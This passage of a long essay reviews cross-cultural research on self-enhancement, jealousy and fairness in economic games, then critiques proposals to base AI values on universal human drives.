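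Americans spent longer on the word problems if they had succeeded at the first set, and Japanese students spent longer if they had failed. The evidence for the Japanese result is much stronger. A difference that large would occur by chance in fewer than two in a thousand experiments, compared with about one in ten for the American result. If the groups were of equal size, the test statistics imply a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations among the Japanese and 0.4 among the Americans. The 2001 paper also found that Japanese students who failed considered the task more important than those who succeeded did, while the reverse was true of North Americans. Heine and his co-authors inferred that the Japanese treated failure as a sign of where they needed to work harder.

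Politeness is unlikely to explain this. A student who wants to look modest may rate herself harshly on a questionnaire, but these students believed that nobody would see their scores and that the extra problems were not part of the study.

In Chile the pattern was less clear. Heine and Raineri chose the country because it is collectivist, and they wanted to know whether Chileans would behave like the Japanese. The 60 students in their analysis averaged the following times, in seconds:

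| First test | Word problems | Drawing puzzle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 129 | 539 | 668 |
| Failure | 134 | 246 | 380 |

Failure had no effect on how long Chileans worked at the word problems. Heine and Raineri nevertheless call the pattern self-improving, because students who had succeeded moved on to something new while those who had failed were less inclined to. But the last column shows that students who failed did much less work altogether, so they may have been discouraged rather than striving to improve.

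### Adding up the studies

Persistence is one of many ways to look for self-enhancement. Researchers have also compared people's ratings of themselves with their friends' ratings, asked how likely they think they are to get divorced or fall ill, and tested whether they remember successes better than failures. To combine such different measures, a meta-analysis converts each result into standard deviations:

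*d* = (average in one group or condition − average in the other) ÷ typical spread of scores

*In Search of East Asian Self-Enhancement* (Heine and Hamamura, 2007) gathers the published studies that compared self-enhancement in East Asians and Westerners, with more than 33,000 participants in all. Westerners self-enhanced more in 88 of 91 comparisons, and the average difference was 0.84 standard deviations. If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen Westerner will self-enhance more than a randomly chosen East Asian about 72% of the time.

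They also calculated how far each group leaned towards self-praise or self-criticism. The average was 0.87 for Westerners and −0.01 for East Asians living in East Asia. An earlier version of the analysis, which Norenzayan and Heine cited in their 2005 paper, gave almost the same figures, 0.86 and about −0.02. Asian Americans came in between, at 0.52, which suggests the difference comes from where people live and not only from ancestry.

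An average near zero could mean that East Asians see themselves accurately, or that they praise themselves in some studies and criticise themselves in others. The second is closer to the truth. A table of 45 studies in Heine (2005), *Where Is the Evidence for Pancultural Self-Enhancement?*, lists the method of each study and whether its East Asian sample was significantly biased in either direction. Grouping the studies by method gives the following counts:

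| Method | Studies | Self-enhancing | No clear bias | Self-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing oneself with the average person | 11 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| All other methods | 34 | 7 | 9 | 18 |

Researchers therefore usually find self-enhancement among East Asians when they ask people to compare themselves with the average, but usually do not when they use another method. Much of the dispute has been about which methods to trust.

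### Traits that a culture prizes

Sedikides, Gaertner and Toguchi argued in 2003 that researchers had been asking East Asians about the wrong traits. They held that people everywhere self-enhance on the traits their own culture values, so Americans will think themselves unusually independent and Japanese people unusually cooperative.

In the first study, American and Japanese students compared themselves with most other people. The Japanese students claimed to have more collectivist traits and behaviours than others, but not more individualist ones. The Americans showed the reverse. In a second study, Americans who described themselves as independent claimed to surpass others in individualist ways, while those who described themselves as closely tied to others claimed to surpass them in collectivist ways.

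Heine objected that the Japanese students were living in the United States and answered in English, both of which earlier research had found to make East Asians self-enhance more. The second study had no East Asian participants. Heine thought a convincing test should compare the groups most likely to differ, and pointed out that the psychologist Paul Ekman went to the interior of New Guinea to study facial expressions rather than test foreign students in San Francisco.

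Also, not all the traits were flattering. The behaviours included screaming at one's group when convinced that it is wrong, and avoiding conflict with it at any cost. Someone who says she screams more than most people is describing herself as an individualist, but not necessarily praising herself. This is a serious problem for the study, because self-enhancement requires people to claim something they consider good.

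Heine also doubted the comparison with the average, which both 2003 studies used. People tend to rate any particular person, even a stranger chosen at random, above the average of that person's group. They do the same with a randomly chosen fragrance, which has no bearing on their self-esteem. Rating oneself above average may therefore reflect a quirk in how people compare one thing with a group. Because the quirk should be stronger for very positive traits, it could also explain why Japanese participants rate themselves especially high on traits they consider important. When Heine and Hamamura had people compare themselves with one specific, anonymous person instead, the link between importance and self-enhancement disappeared among the Japanese but remained among Canadians.

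Both sides then turned to meta-analysis. Sedikides, Gaertner and Jack Vevea combined eight papers in 2005 and concluded that people in East and West alike self-enhance more on the traits they find important. Heine, Kitayama and Hamamura (2007), in *Inclusion of Additional Studies Yields Different Conclusions*, replied that this analysis had left out six relevant papers, all with contrary results. Sedikides and his co-authors answered by separating the results that came from validated, relevant measures from the rest. In a second reply, *Which Studies Test Whether Self-Enhancement Is Pancultural?* (2007), Heine, Kitayama and Hamamura reported that 27 of the 29 results Sedikides's team had accepted, and none of the 24 it had rejected, came from comparisons with the average.

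Excluding a poor measure is reasonable, and a study that ignores which traits people care about can't test a theory about those traits. But criteria that accept almost only one method can support only a conclusion about that method. Heine's side has a similar problem, because its overall average of −0.01 mixes traits East Asians care about with traits they may not care about.

In 2020, Ethan Zell, Sedikides and others published a much larger meta-analysis of comparisons with the average, which combined 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.78 standard deviations. The effect was larger among European Americans than among East Asians, especially for individualist traits. This fits the claim that culture affects which traits people flatter themselves about, but it also confirms a cultural difference even with the method most favourable to the universalist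 side. The meta-analysis does not resolve the objection about fragrances.

### Hunger and eating

Sedikides, Gaertner and Cai (2015), in *On the Panculturality of Self-enhancement and Self-protection Motivation*, distinguish the motive to self-enhance from the behaviour it leads to. They compare the motive to hunger, saying that culture can affect how much people eat but not how hungry they get. Similarly, a person who lives where modesty wins approval might satisfy the motive to self-enhance by criticising herself.

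The comparison with hunger is helpful, but it makes the theory harder to test, because self-praise and self-criticism could both express the motive. Hunger has other signs, such as how long someone has gone without food. Sedikides and colleagues offer several such signs for the wish to self-enhance.

Chinese and American participants rated how much they would like friends, parents, teachers and classmates to tell them that they were great, how they could be better, that they were average, or nothing. Both groups most wanted to hear that they were great and how they could be better, and neither cared to hear that they were average. This is good evidence that Chinese participants like praise, and it doesn't depend on their comparing themselves with the average. It is weaker evidence that they don't want criticism, because advice on how to be a better friend usually includes some. Participants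 could also rate both praise and advice highly, whereas a student who has just failed may have to choose between protecting her self-image and working on her weakness.

East Asians usually report lower self-esteem than Westerners, though still above the midpoint of the scale. Sedikides and colleagues report that the difference disappears after controlling for modesty, which suggests that East Asians hide a high opinion of themselves. However, modest people may really have a lower opinion of themselves, in which case controlling for modesty removes part of the difference the researchers set out to measure.

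The Implicit Association Test avoids relying on what people are willing to admit by measuring how quickly they link words about themselves with pleasant and unpleasant words. East Asians link themselves with pleasant words about as strongly as Westerners do, and this was the only one of Heine and Hamamura's 30 methods that did not show more self-enhancement in the West. Both sides accept this result but disagree about what it means. The test shows that someone has a good opinion of herself, but it doesn't measure how hard she will work to keep it, which is what a motive would determine.

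Sedikides and colleagues also asked Chinese and American participants to divide an imaginary sum of money among three parts of the self: the unique individual, the person in close relationships, and the member of groups. Participants from both countries gave the most to the individual. This is evidence against the idea that people in collectivist cultures care little for themselves as individuals, but people can value themselves highly and still want to hear about their faults.

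*Self-Enhancement and Self-Effacement*, an open textbook page from Maricopa Community Colleges, calls the universalist view the more commonly accepted one. It describes the view as the claim that all cultures self-enhance but differ in how, when and to what extent. On Norenzayan and Heine's ladder, a process that people use to different extents is a functional universal at most. Sedikides and colleagues make the stronger claim that the motive itself is equally strong in East and West. Much of Heine's evidence is compatible with the textbook's version, since even his table includes 16 studies in which East Asians self-enhanced.

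### Being a good self by local standards

Heine has never denied that people everywhere want some kind of positive self-regard. In his 2005 reply, he distinguished two meanings of the phrase, self-enhancement and "being a good self", which means trying to be the sort of person one's culture considers appropriate, good and significant. He thinks the second is universal and believes that Sedikides's side agrees.

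He compares self-enhancement to belief in reincarnation. Nearly all cultures believe in some kind of afterlife, but many don't believe in reincarnation, so a theory of why humans believe in reincarnation would explain the wrong thing. In his view, self-enhancement is likewise one culture's way of being a good self. North Americans pursue that goal by dwelling on their strengths, while East Asians correct their weaknesses and maintain *face*, the standing that other people grant them.

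The main reason to believe in this broader drive is that people depend on each other. Someone who meets the standards of those around her gains status and allies, whatever the standards are. There is also some direct evidence. Sedikides and colleagues cite research in 20 cultural samples on four possible sources of self-esteem: gaining status, controlling one's life, doing one's duty and benefiting others. Participants drew on all four, but especially on those that other people in their culture considered most important. Experiments in Western and East Asian countries have found that reminders of death make people try harder to defend or raise their self-esteem.

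The claim is plausible but would be hard to refute. Heine concedes that researchers have no common way of measuring the different routes to being a good self. A gangster and a monk from the same town could both count as good selves if an observer can choose whose standards to apply to each. To test the claim, researchers would have to identify a person's standards before seeing how she behaves.

### What each description predicts after a failure

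Suppose a student in Kyoto and a student in Chicago have failed the word test. Each can go back to the word problems or try the drawing puzzle.

If people everywhere dwell on their strengths and avoid their weaknesses, both students should try the puzzle. This is a definite prediction, worth 1 bit, but the Japanese results contradict it. If the claim is instead that people self-enhance on the traits their culture prizes, we have to know how much each culture prizes creativity before we can predict what the students will do. Even then, the theory mainly predicts which failures will hurt, rather than how people will respond to them. The psychologist William James wrote that he was mortified if others knew more psychology than he did, but was content to know no Greek. After a failure in psychology, someone like him has reason to study more so that he can feel superior later, but he also has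 reason to avoid the subject so that he feels better now.

Heine, Kitayama and colleagues traced part of the difference between Japan and the United States to beliefs about how much effort helps. A conditional rule may therefore fit the results better, such as that people everywhere return to a failed task if they think practice will improve their score, and otherwise move on. This rule would predict different behaviour in Kyoto and Chicago. Researchers could also test it within one city by comparing students who hold different beliefs about effort.

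Knowing the local standard also helps, though perhaps not much. Suppose we would have put the chance that the Kyoto student would go back to the word problems at 50 per cent, and knowing the standard raised it to 70 per cent. Our uncertainty would fall from 1 bit to about 0.88, a drop of only 0.12 bits.

Both sides could accept that people want to be good by local standards, but we can't use that description to predict what the student will do until we know the standards. If she wants to be a good student, she will go back to the word problems if her teachers admire people who keep at what they find difficult, but she will go to the puzzle if they admire people who quickly find out what they are good at.

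## Field studies of drives that vary with circumstances

People everywhere may return to a failed task when they think practice will help. If so, students in Kyoto and Chicago could follow the same rule but act differently because their beliefs about practice differ. A shared rule like this is the most promising candidate for a universal that applies to everyone and still helps predict what they will do. Researchers have looked for such rules outside the laboratory, in how people judge infidelity, share money with strangers and look after their children.

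### Calluses and reaction norms

Brown compares conditional universals to calluses. In biology, the thickening of skin under friction is a facultative adaptation, an evolved response that appears only under certain conditions, so a rower has calluses that an accountant may lack. Brown adds that the varying results of such a mechanism may look like cultural differences.

The range of traits that one set of genes can produce in different environments is its reaction norm. For calluses we could draw it as a curve, with friction along the bottom and the thickness of the skin up the side. The same idea applied to behaviour is:

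behaviour = *f*(condition)

Here *f* is the rule that everyone shares, and the condition is whatever differs between their circumstances.

To test a claim about *f*, researchers have to measure the condition in many places. With only two societies, almost any difference in circumstances could seem to explain a difference in behaviour. Researchers should also say beforehand which condition they expect to matter and in which direction. If they test 20 conditions that are unrelated to the behaviour, on average one will pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance.

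### Jealousy and what fathers invest

*Patterns of paternal investment predict cross-cultural variation in jealous response* (Scelza, Prall and colleagues, 2019) starts from parental investment theory, which concerns what parents gain and lose by putting effort into their young. A man who spends years feeding and carrying his wife's children loses more if another man fathered them, and a woman who relies on her husband's help loses more if he gives it to another family. Both sexes should therefore mind infidelity more where fathers invest more.

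The researchers also expected people to mind less where extramarital sex is common. Its frequency was the closest measure they had of paternity certainty, since a husband there has less reason to be sure that his wife's children are his. According to the theory, he should then invest less in them and have less to protect. Third, they expected people to mind less where women outnumber men.

The study included 1,048 people in 11 populations. Eight were small-scale societies, and the others were in Los Angeles, Okinawa and urban India. Anthropologists who knew each population scored how much time fathers spend with their children and how much they provide in food, marriage payments and inheritance. Participants rated sexual and emotional infidelity, by a man and by a woman, on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". For example, participants among the Himba, who herd livestock in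 Namibia, rated how good or bad it is if a Himba man has sex with someone other than his wife.

For sexual infidelity, the statistical model gave these probabilities that each condition goes with harsher ratings, as predicted:

| Condition | Infidelity by a man | Infidelity by a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Fathers spend more time with their children | 97% | 87% |
| Fathers provide more | 98% | 79% |
| Extramarital sex is less common | 98% | 90% |

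The sex ratio had no clear effect on its own, and the results for emotional infidelity were generally weaker.

The predictions came from an existing theory, so the results are better evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards. But the table supports one half of the theory, the fear of losing a husband's help, more than the other. If husbands mainly fear raising another man's child, fathers' investment should matter most for infidelity by women, but the evidence is weaker for infidelity by women.

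Scelza and colleagues do not quantify how much of the variation between populations paternal investment explains, but they show that people's population predicts their ratings much better than their sex does. However, the study covers only 11 populations, which also differ in religion, law and wealth, so the association with paternal investment could be due to some other difference between them.

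The rating scale also measures something closer to a moral rule than to a drive. A Himba woman might say that affairs are not so bad and still be furious when her own husband has one. The study came closer to measuring feelings when it asked participants which would upset them more, a partner's sexual or emotional infidelity. In 9 of the 11 populations, men chose sexual infidelity more often than women did, but this choice doesn't show how upsetting either kind would be. In an earlier study, most Himba also chose sexual infidelity, but they added that neither kind would upset them very much.

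### Dividing money with strangers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with an anonymous partner. If the partner accepts, both get their shares, and if not, neither gets anything. Partners who cared only about money would accept any offer, so a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. University students, however, offer 40 to 45 per cent of the sum on average.

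In *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) had 564 pairs of people in 15 small-scale societies play the game for at least a day's wages. The average offer ranged from about 25 per cent of the money, among the Quichua of Ecuador and the Machiguenga of Peru, to 58 per cent in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling community. Responses varied just as much. The Tsimane accepted all 70 offers they received, although nearly half were for 30 per cent or less. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, refused 9 of the 21 offers of 20 per cent or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than 50 per cent.

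The researchers suspected from the start that the way people make a living would matter. Before analysing the data, the fieldworkers ranked the societies they had studied on several characteristics, including how far people depend on cooperation with non-relatives and how often they buy and sell. For each ranking, they stood in a line and sorted themselves by comparing their society with those of the people next to them. Payoffs to cooperation and an index of market integration together explained 47 per cent of the variance in average offers between societies, and offers were higher where either was higher.

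This result was partly predicted and partly fitted to the data. The general idea came first, but the researchers built the market index by combining three rankings that turned out to be closely related. The rankings were subjective, and Henrich, who made one of them, already knew the results of the games. An outside expert who did not know them produced a very similar ranking, which is reassuring. *In Search of Homo Economicus*, an earlier report on the project by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, put the share explained at 68 per cent. The later figure is adjusted for the number of predictors, but that adjustment would only reduce 68 to about 63. The rest of the gap shows how much such a figure depends on the details of the analysis when there are so few societies.

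The rule explains much less of the variation between individuals. Differences between groups accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variance in individual offers, and the rule explains 47 per cent of that, or about 6 per cent of the total. People's own dealings with markets hardly mattered either. Wage labour had no significant relation to offers in six of the societies studied, and the Orma of Kenya were the only clear exception. This does not fit the comparison with calluses, because a callus grows where a particular person's hand is rubbed, while a person's offer seems to depend on how the whole group lives.

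Groups that live side by side can still behave differently. The Achuar and Quichua of one community in Ecuador often intermarry. The researcher paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of refusal, but the Achuar offered 43 per cent on average and the Quichua only 25 per cent.

### A second round of games

Henrich (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, reports a second round in 15 populations, 10 of them new to the project. This time the researchers predicted that market integration, measured as the percentage of its calories a household bought, would raise offers. They also used the dictator game, in which fear of refusal can't explain a generous offer because the partner has to take whatever the first player gives.

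Average offers in the dictator game ranged from 26 to 47 per cent, and market integration explained 52 per cent of the variation between populations. More market-integrated populations also made higher offers in the ultimatum game. These results are the strongest evidence for a shared rule in any of these studies, because the researchers made the prediction before testing it, mostly on new populations.

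New Guinea was the main exception. The Au bought only about 1 per cent of their calories but still made relatively high offers, as they had in the first round. The researchers added another New Guinea population, the Sursurunga, and found the same pattern. Because two such populations gave the region too much weight, they also repeated the analysis leaving out one at a time. Market integration explained 58 per cent of the variation without the Sursurunga and 71 per cent without the Au. These figures are useful as checks, but a universal rule has to cover the Au as well.

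We can express the result in bits. If offers follow a bell curve, a set of predictors that explains a share *R*² of the variance reduces our uncertainty by

−½ log₂(1 − *R*²)

An *R*² of 0.52 for a population's average offer corresponds to about 0.53 bits of information. For a single person's dictator offer, a model with market integration, religion, wealth, age and several other predictors had an *R*² of only 0.10, or about 0.08 bits. Knowing how much food people buy therefore helps predict their society's average offer, but helps very little in predicting one person's offer.

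### Caring for children and having them

Evolutionary theories also predict when parents will put more or less effort into their children. *Human parental effort and environmental risk* (2007) used the 186-society sample to test whether parents do less where care cannot improve a child's chances of survival. Mothers gave less care in societies with more famine and war. Maternal care increased as disease went from low to moderate levels, then decreased at higher levels.

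The curve makes sense if careful feeding and hygiene save many children from moderate disease but few from the worst epidemics. The theory predicts that care will drop at some point, but researchers need data to find out where. A drop in care is also hard to interpret. A starving mother may carry her baby less because she is weak, without any evolved tendency to hold back when care is futile. Researchers could separate the two explanations by studying mothers who have enough to eat in places where many children die whatever their parents do. Galton's problem applies here too, since neighbouring societies share famines and wars as well as customs.

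The same reasoning applies to when people have children. Suppose a woman can save enough by waiting five years to start a family to make each child 5 per cent more likely to survive, ignoring the fertile years she loses. If her risk of dying is 2 per cent a year, her chance of living through the wait is about 90 per cent. By waiting, she can then expect about 0.95 surviving children (1.05 × 0.90) for every one she would have had by starting at once. If her risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the figure is about 1.04. The same rule, "choose the timing that leaves more surviving children", therefore favours early births in the first case and late births in the second.

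The simple rule that people have as many children as they can feed does worse, because birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) discusses the choice between having more children and investing more in each. One could save the rule by adding that children in rich countries need long and expensive schooling to do well. That may be true, but adding it because birth rates have fallen is fitting the rule to the result. Researchers could turn it into a prediction by measuring the cost of schooling in a new set of countries and then forecasting their birth rates.

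### Does culture supply part of the rule?

Norenzayan, Schaller and Heine (2006), in *Evolution and Culture*, distinguish two ways societies could differ even if people everywhere are born alike. People may learn different things from those around them, or the same flexible tendency may respond differently to different surroundings. A callus is purely a response to surroundings, but behavior in the games seems to involve a lot of learning.

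In another game, Orma players could put money into a common pot, which the experimenter increased and divided equally. The Orma at once compared this to the *harambee*, a collection for a village project such as a school, and named the game after it. Richer households are supposed to give more to a harambee, and richer players gave more in the game. Wealth made no difference in the ultimatum game, which the Orma did not connect with the harambee. Players apparently looked for a familiar situation that resembled the game and followed the custom for it.

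Customs might also explain the refusals in New Guinea, where accepting a large gift puts a person in debt to the giver. The same may be true of the Aché and the Hadza, who both forage and share meat but have different customs for sharing it. Aché hunters often leave their catch outside the camp for others to find, while Hadza hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat home. The Aché offered 48 per cent on average and refused nothing, whereas the Hadza offered 33 per cent and refused often.

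Beliefs can affect jealousy in the same way. Several Tsimane women said that a man's children would fall ill if he had sex with another woman, because he would stop caring for them, but not if he was only emotionally attached to her. These women and women in Los Angeles may share a rule, such as "mind whatever threatens your children's support", but disagree about what threatens it.

A more realistic formula would therefore be:

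behaviour = *f*(condition, local norms and beliefs)

Henrich and colleagues suggest that humans evolved to acquire the preferences that suit the institutions around them. If so, much of what looked like a rule about markets is a local norm, and the universal part is the capacity to learn norms. That capacity alone would fit any norm, so researchers would have to record the local norms before predicting behavior, as with the drive to be a good self. The explanation of the New Guinea refusals came after the games, so a better test would be to predict that people in other societies where large gifts create debts will also refuse generous offers.

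Norenzayan and colleagues report that people of Asian descent in North America become more psychologically similar to their neighbours the longer they have been there, and that third-generation Asian-Canadians are indistinguishable from other Canadians. This suggests that people do not simply adjust to their current circumstances. If they did, the immigrants themselves would have changed as soon as they settled in.

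### What the rules predict in a new society

Suppose an anthropologist visits two unstudied valleys. People in the first buy 60 per cent of their calories, and people in the second buy 20 per cent. In Henrich's model, each extra percentage point of calories bought goes with a 0.17-point increase in dictator offers, so she should expect offers to be about 7 points higher in the first valley. If fathers in the first valley also spend more time with their children, she should expect people there to judge infidelity more harshly than in the second. Both forecasts have the merit that they could turn out wrong, and the first would probably fail if the second valley were in New Guinea.

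She would still not know which acts count as infidelity in either valley, or whether a betrayed wife would shout, move out or ask her brothers to intervene. She also would not know who counts as a stranger when there is money to share. She would have to ask people, and would then be learning their norms rather than deducing them from a universal rule.

### Predicting and recommending

People could not work out what they ought to do even from a perfect forecast. If husbands are more jealous where fathers invest more in their children, a marriage counsellor in Los Angeles can expect a client to be more upset by his wife's affair than a Himba man would be, but she cannot conclude from this that he should be upset or is entitled to read his wife's messages.

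An evolved function does not justify a response either. Kennair, Bendixen and Schmitt (2025), in *Male Sex, Masculinization, Sexual Orientation, and Gynephilia Synergistically Predict Increased Sexual Jealousy*, point out that jealousy may help people keep a partner but often has devastating consequences. Scelza and colleagues mention foot binding and purdah, the seclusion of women, as responses to the risk of infidelity. Both practices may have made husbands more certain that their children were their own, but that does not justify them.

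A recommendation needs an aim that the person receiving it shares, so it can differ from a forecast. Henrich and colleagues used the pattern of refusals in the ultimatum game to estimate which offer would earn a proposer the most money. For the Achuar, the most pessimistic of 1,000 estimates was 30 per cent, but they offered more than 40 per cent on average. A forecast of an Achuar player's offer should therefore be more than 40 per cent, while advice to a player who wants only money should be 30 per cent or less, and neither figure is a judgement about what would be fair.

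## Proposals to base AI values on universal drives

The designer of an AI for worldwide use has to choose its aims before she knows who will ask it for advice. Basing them on a drive that all humans share seems to avoid two problems. If she takes the aims from her own country, users elsewhere can fairly complain that she is imposing its customs on them. If she lets every user supply the aims, she still needs a rule for users who want to harm each other. Nobody could reject a universal drive as foreign, and the system would start with some information about what a user wants before the first conversation.

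*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) illustrates what can happen without such knowledge. A household robot correctly infers that the family cat is nutritious and cooks it. The robot isn't malicious, but its designers never told it why people keep cats. A ban on cooking pets wouldn't fully solve the problem, because on a farm the same animal may be kept both as a companion and for food.

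Designers also have an incentive to describe drives broadly. Users may object to a description that doesn't fit them, whereas a description that gives too little guidance causes trouble only later, when the system has to act. Four proposals show how writers on AI have tried to use a shared drive to decide how an AI should act. They differ in whether the AI should have the drive itself or only serve people who have it, since an AI could recognise a drive in people without sharing it.

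### Seven mammalian emotions

Sarma and Hay wanted AI systems to learn human values by watching people, not from rules that designers write in advance. One technique they had in mind was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's choices and works out which goals would explain them. A program that starts with no idea of what people want may need many observations and could do damage in the meantime, so Sarma and Hay looked for a good first guess.

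The proposal draws on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems in mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Seeking makes an animal explore, and panic or grief is the pain a young animal feels when it loses its carer. They claim that every mammal has all seven, which would make them innate universals in Brown's sense and extend them far beyond humans. The evidence is that mammals behave in similar ways and that the brain regions involved lie mostly below the cortex, in parts that mammals share, though play is harder to locate than the other systems.

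This is evidence for shared emotions, and it bears on values only to the extent that values grow out of emotions, which Sarma and Hay assume. They divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. Later, in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), Sarma, Safron and Hay suggested another division, with a layer for specifically human elaborations such as storytelling and gift giving. They also said that doubts about whether findings in biology and psychology can be reproduced were a key obstacle, and they began collecting suggestions for studies to repeat.

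The link between drives and conduct is statistical. Suppose a program has to be 99 per cent sure whether a user puts family before status, and each choice it observes is three times as likely under the right answer as under the wrong one. If it starts at even odds, it needs five choices, because 3⁵ = 243 exceeds the required odds of 99 to 1, while 3⁴ = 81 does not. If it starts 90 per cent confident that people put family first, it needs only three choices for a user who does, but seven for a user who doesn't. A first guess based on a universal therefore means the program needs fewer observations for typical users and more for exceptions, but the observations still determine its final answer.

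Sarma and Hay also hoped that an AI would find agreement where people see only conflict. They borrow an example from negotiation theory, in which one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian. If the first wants spices and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant would please both. The cuisines they asked for are their *positions*, and the spices and noodles are their *values*. Sarma and Hay suggest that many quarrels between cultures may be of this kind.

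Some conflicts can probably be resolved, but the solution depends on quite specific knowledge of what each person wants. Suppose a woman's father falls ill eight hours from her job. Paying a neighbour to look in on him resolves the conflict if he wants someone to cook and check on him, but not if he wants his daughter. Both wishes come under "care", so an AI that knew only the seven systems couldn't tell which he had.

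The proposal also predates today's language models, which learn a lot about human motives from text before anyone trains them to be helpful. Sarma and Hay imagined an AI with a mammalian goal structure at its core that would study all digitised literature and cinema. Current models have been trained on much of that literature without such a core, and a list of seven emotions would probably add little to what they can already describe.

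### Five conditions for human existence

Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, start from what humanity needs to go on existing. AI companies often say that their models should be helpful, harmless and honest, and Hou and Green ask what the models should be helpful for. They answer with five values: survival, sustainable intergenerational existence (having children and leaving them a liveable environment), society, education and truth.

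These are needs of groups. Hou and Green hold that a people must collectively do all five to last, though not everyone has to have children or live among others, and some people die in war to protect the rest. Because the claim is about what a people needs to survive, no survey of motives could establish or refute it. The claim also doesn't show that individuals have five matching drives, since a people could survive through the side effects of what its members want. For example, couples who want sex and company will produce a next generation even if none of them thinks about the species.

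The main argument is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which tries to refute a position by drawing an absurd conclusion from it. If people valued the opposite of any of the five, humanity would die out and nobody would be left to value anything. Valuing extinction therefore means valuing the end of all valuing, which Hou and Green consider absurd.

It would certainly be terrible, but it isn't a contradiction. A smoker can want to stop wanting cigarettes, and someone could likewise want all wanting to end. The argument shows that valuing depends on survival, but concluding that valuing ought to continue requires a further premise. Nearly everyone would grant that premise, but they probably already cared about human survival.

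The argument is weaker for truth. Our ancestors survived with many false beliefs, as Hou and Green acknowledge, so survival requires only beliefs that are "true enough". This low standard would permit an AI to tell people comforting falsehoods about their talents, because people can survive such flattery. Hou and Green suggest that the five values, read more generously, are also the foundation of a flourishing life. However, the *reductio* supports only the minimal reading, and making an AI truthful would require the generous one.

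Hou and Green also look for agreement in practice. They cite supporting passages from Aristotle, Confucius and Aquinas, and sort the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals under their own headings. Four goals go under survival, five under intergenerational existence, seven under society and one under education. None goes under truth, but they say that all 17 require it, because governments need accurate figures to measure progress. The fact that every goal fits under a heading is weak evidence of a shared foundation, because "society" alone is broad enough to include gender equality, industry and peace.

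Hou and Green acknowledge that the five values are too abstract to judge a model's output by, so designers have to derive intermediate principles from them and then rules for particular situations. "Honest", for example, becomes "do not lie". They also accept that societies will interpret the values differently, sometimes in conflicting ways, and leave open whether one AI could suit all of them. Their examples for survival include software that detects extremists online. Two governments that agree about survival could still disagree about how many private messages such software may read, and they would have to set that limit on grounds other than the five values.

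### Outcomes that shared intuitions do not rank

Evolutionary psychologists explain behaviour by asking how it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. One recent proposal would use evolutionary psychology to define what an AI should learn. Designers would start with a future AI that is already well enough behaved to want to help. They would tell it that "human values" means the preferences humans evolved to have, and the AI would then do most of the research itself.

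These preferences range from flowers, seashores and mild weather to honesty and fairness. Some concern a person's own interests, such as wanting all the money in the bank. Others are compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that most of the money belongs to someone else. Supporters claim that the great majority of people share these dispositions because they share the genes behind them, which would make the dispositions near universals. They have not decided what to do about a small minority who inherited different ones. They also admit that much of evolutionary psychology still consists of plausible stories that are easier to invent than to test. So far, the proposal gives an AI a place to look for human values but little detail about what those values are.

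Supporters accept that shared intuitions do not rank every pair of outcomes. Mathematicians call such a ranking a *partial ordering*. The woman with the sick father can serve as an example, with four possible outcomes:

- A: Her father recovers and she keeps her job.
- B: She gives up her job, moves back and looks after him.
- C: She keeps her job and pays a neighbour to look after him.
- D: Nobody looks after him and he dies alone.

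Suppose nearly everyone agrees that A is better than B and C, and that both are better than D, but people disagree about B and C. An AI that plans by calculation may use a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Here are two that fit the shared intuitions:

| Outcome | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 3 |
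| C | 3 | 8 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Only two of the 24 ways to rank four outcomes without ties fit the intuitions, so the intuitions provide log₂(24 ÷ 2), or about 3.6 bits, of information. But most of that information concerns comparisons she doesn't have to make. If she can bring about only B, C or D, the intuitions rule out D, which provides about 0.6 bits. She still has to choose between B and C, which is the choice she was asking about.

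The size of the numbers matters as well as their order. Suppose a distant hospital offers her father an operation with an even chance of A or D. Both functions rank A above C and C above D, and both value the operation at 5, halfway between 10 and 0. An AI with the first function would recommend the operation over the neighbour, because C scores only 3, but an AI with the second would recommend the neighbour, because C scores 8. Even if everyone agreed on the order of all four outcomes, infinitely many functions would fit that order, and AIs using them would give different advice about risks.

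Some differences in what people value may follow a pattern. If people in every society who grew up in danger cared more about social cohesion and less about individual freedom, supporters of these proposals would count that shared conditional rule as a human value. The AI could then expect different preferences in a besieged town and a safe one, but members of a family split between the two towns would still disagree.

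Under these proposals, the AI would not have the drives. Supporters compare it to a beaver's dam, which serves the beaver and has no interests of its own. A language model trained on human writing may imitate the human wish to stay alive. Supporters think its designers should train it not to imitate that wish, while teaching it to protect the wish in people.

### Suicide as survival

In the 2019 manuscript *Survival Egoism*, Castiglione Ferrari traces nearly everything people do to a single drive. The survival of oneself and one's children is at the bottom of the mind. Above it are layers for family and close friends, acquaintances, the city, the country and finally humanity, and people care about each layer because its members are useful to them. Castiglione Ferrari believes the structure is roughly the same in the vast majority of people, although the size and order of the layers vary.

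The evidence is a short history of the species, in which people form ever larger groups, from foraging families to empires, and keep improving their technology. This history can't establish a drive in individuals. Many peoples joined the Roman Empire because its armies defeated them, so an empire's growth doesn't show that its subjects found each other useful.

Castiglione Ferrari recognises that suicide seems to refute the theory, and responds by dividing personal survival into physical and mental survival, which can conflict. On this account, when a situation becomes unbearable and the person sees no other solution, the drive for mental survival overcomes the drive for physical survival, and the person dies hoping for an afterlife or at least for rest. Castiglione Ferrari calls this the only rational solution available from the person's own perspective. But that perspective can be badly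 mistaken. The Kapauku girl in Syme and colleagues' records saw no way out of a forced marriage, but she lived and her family gave in.

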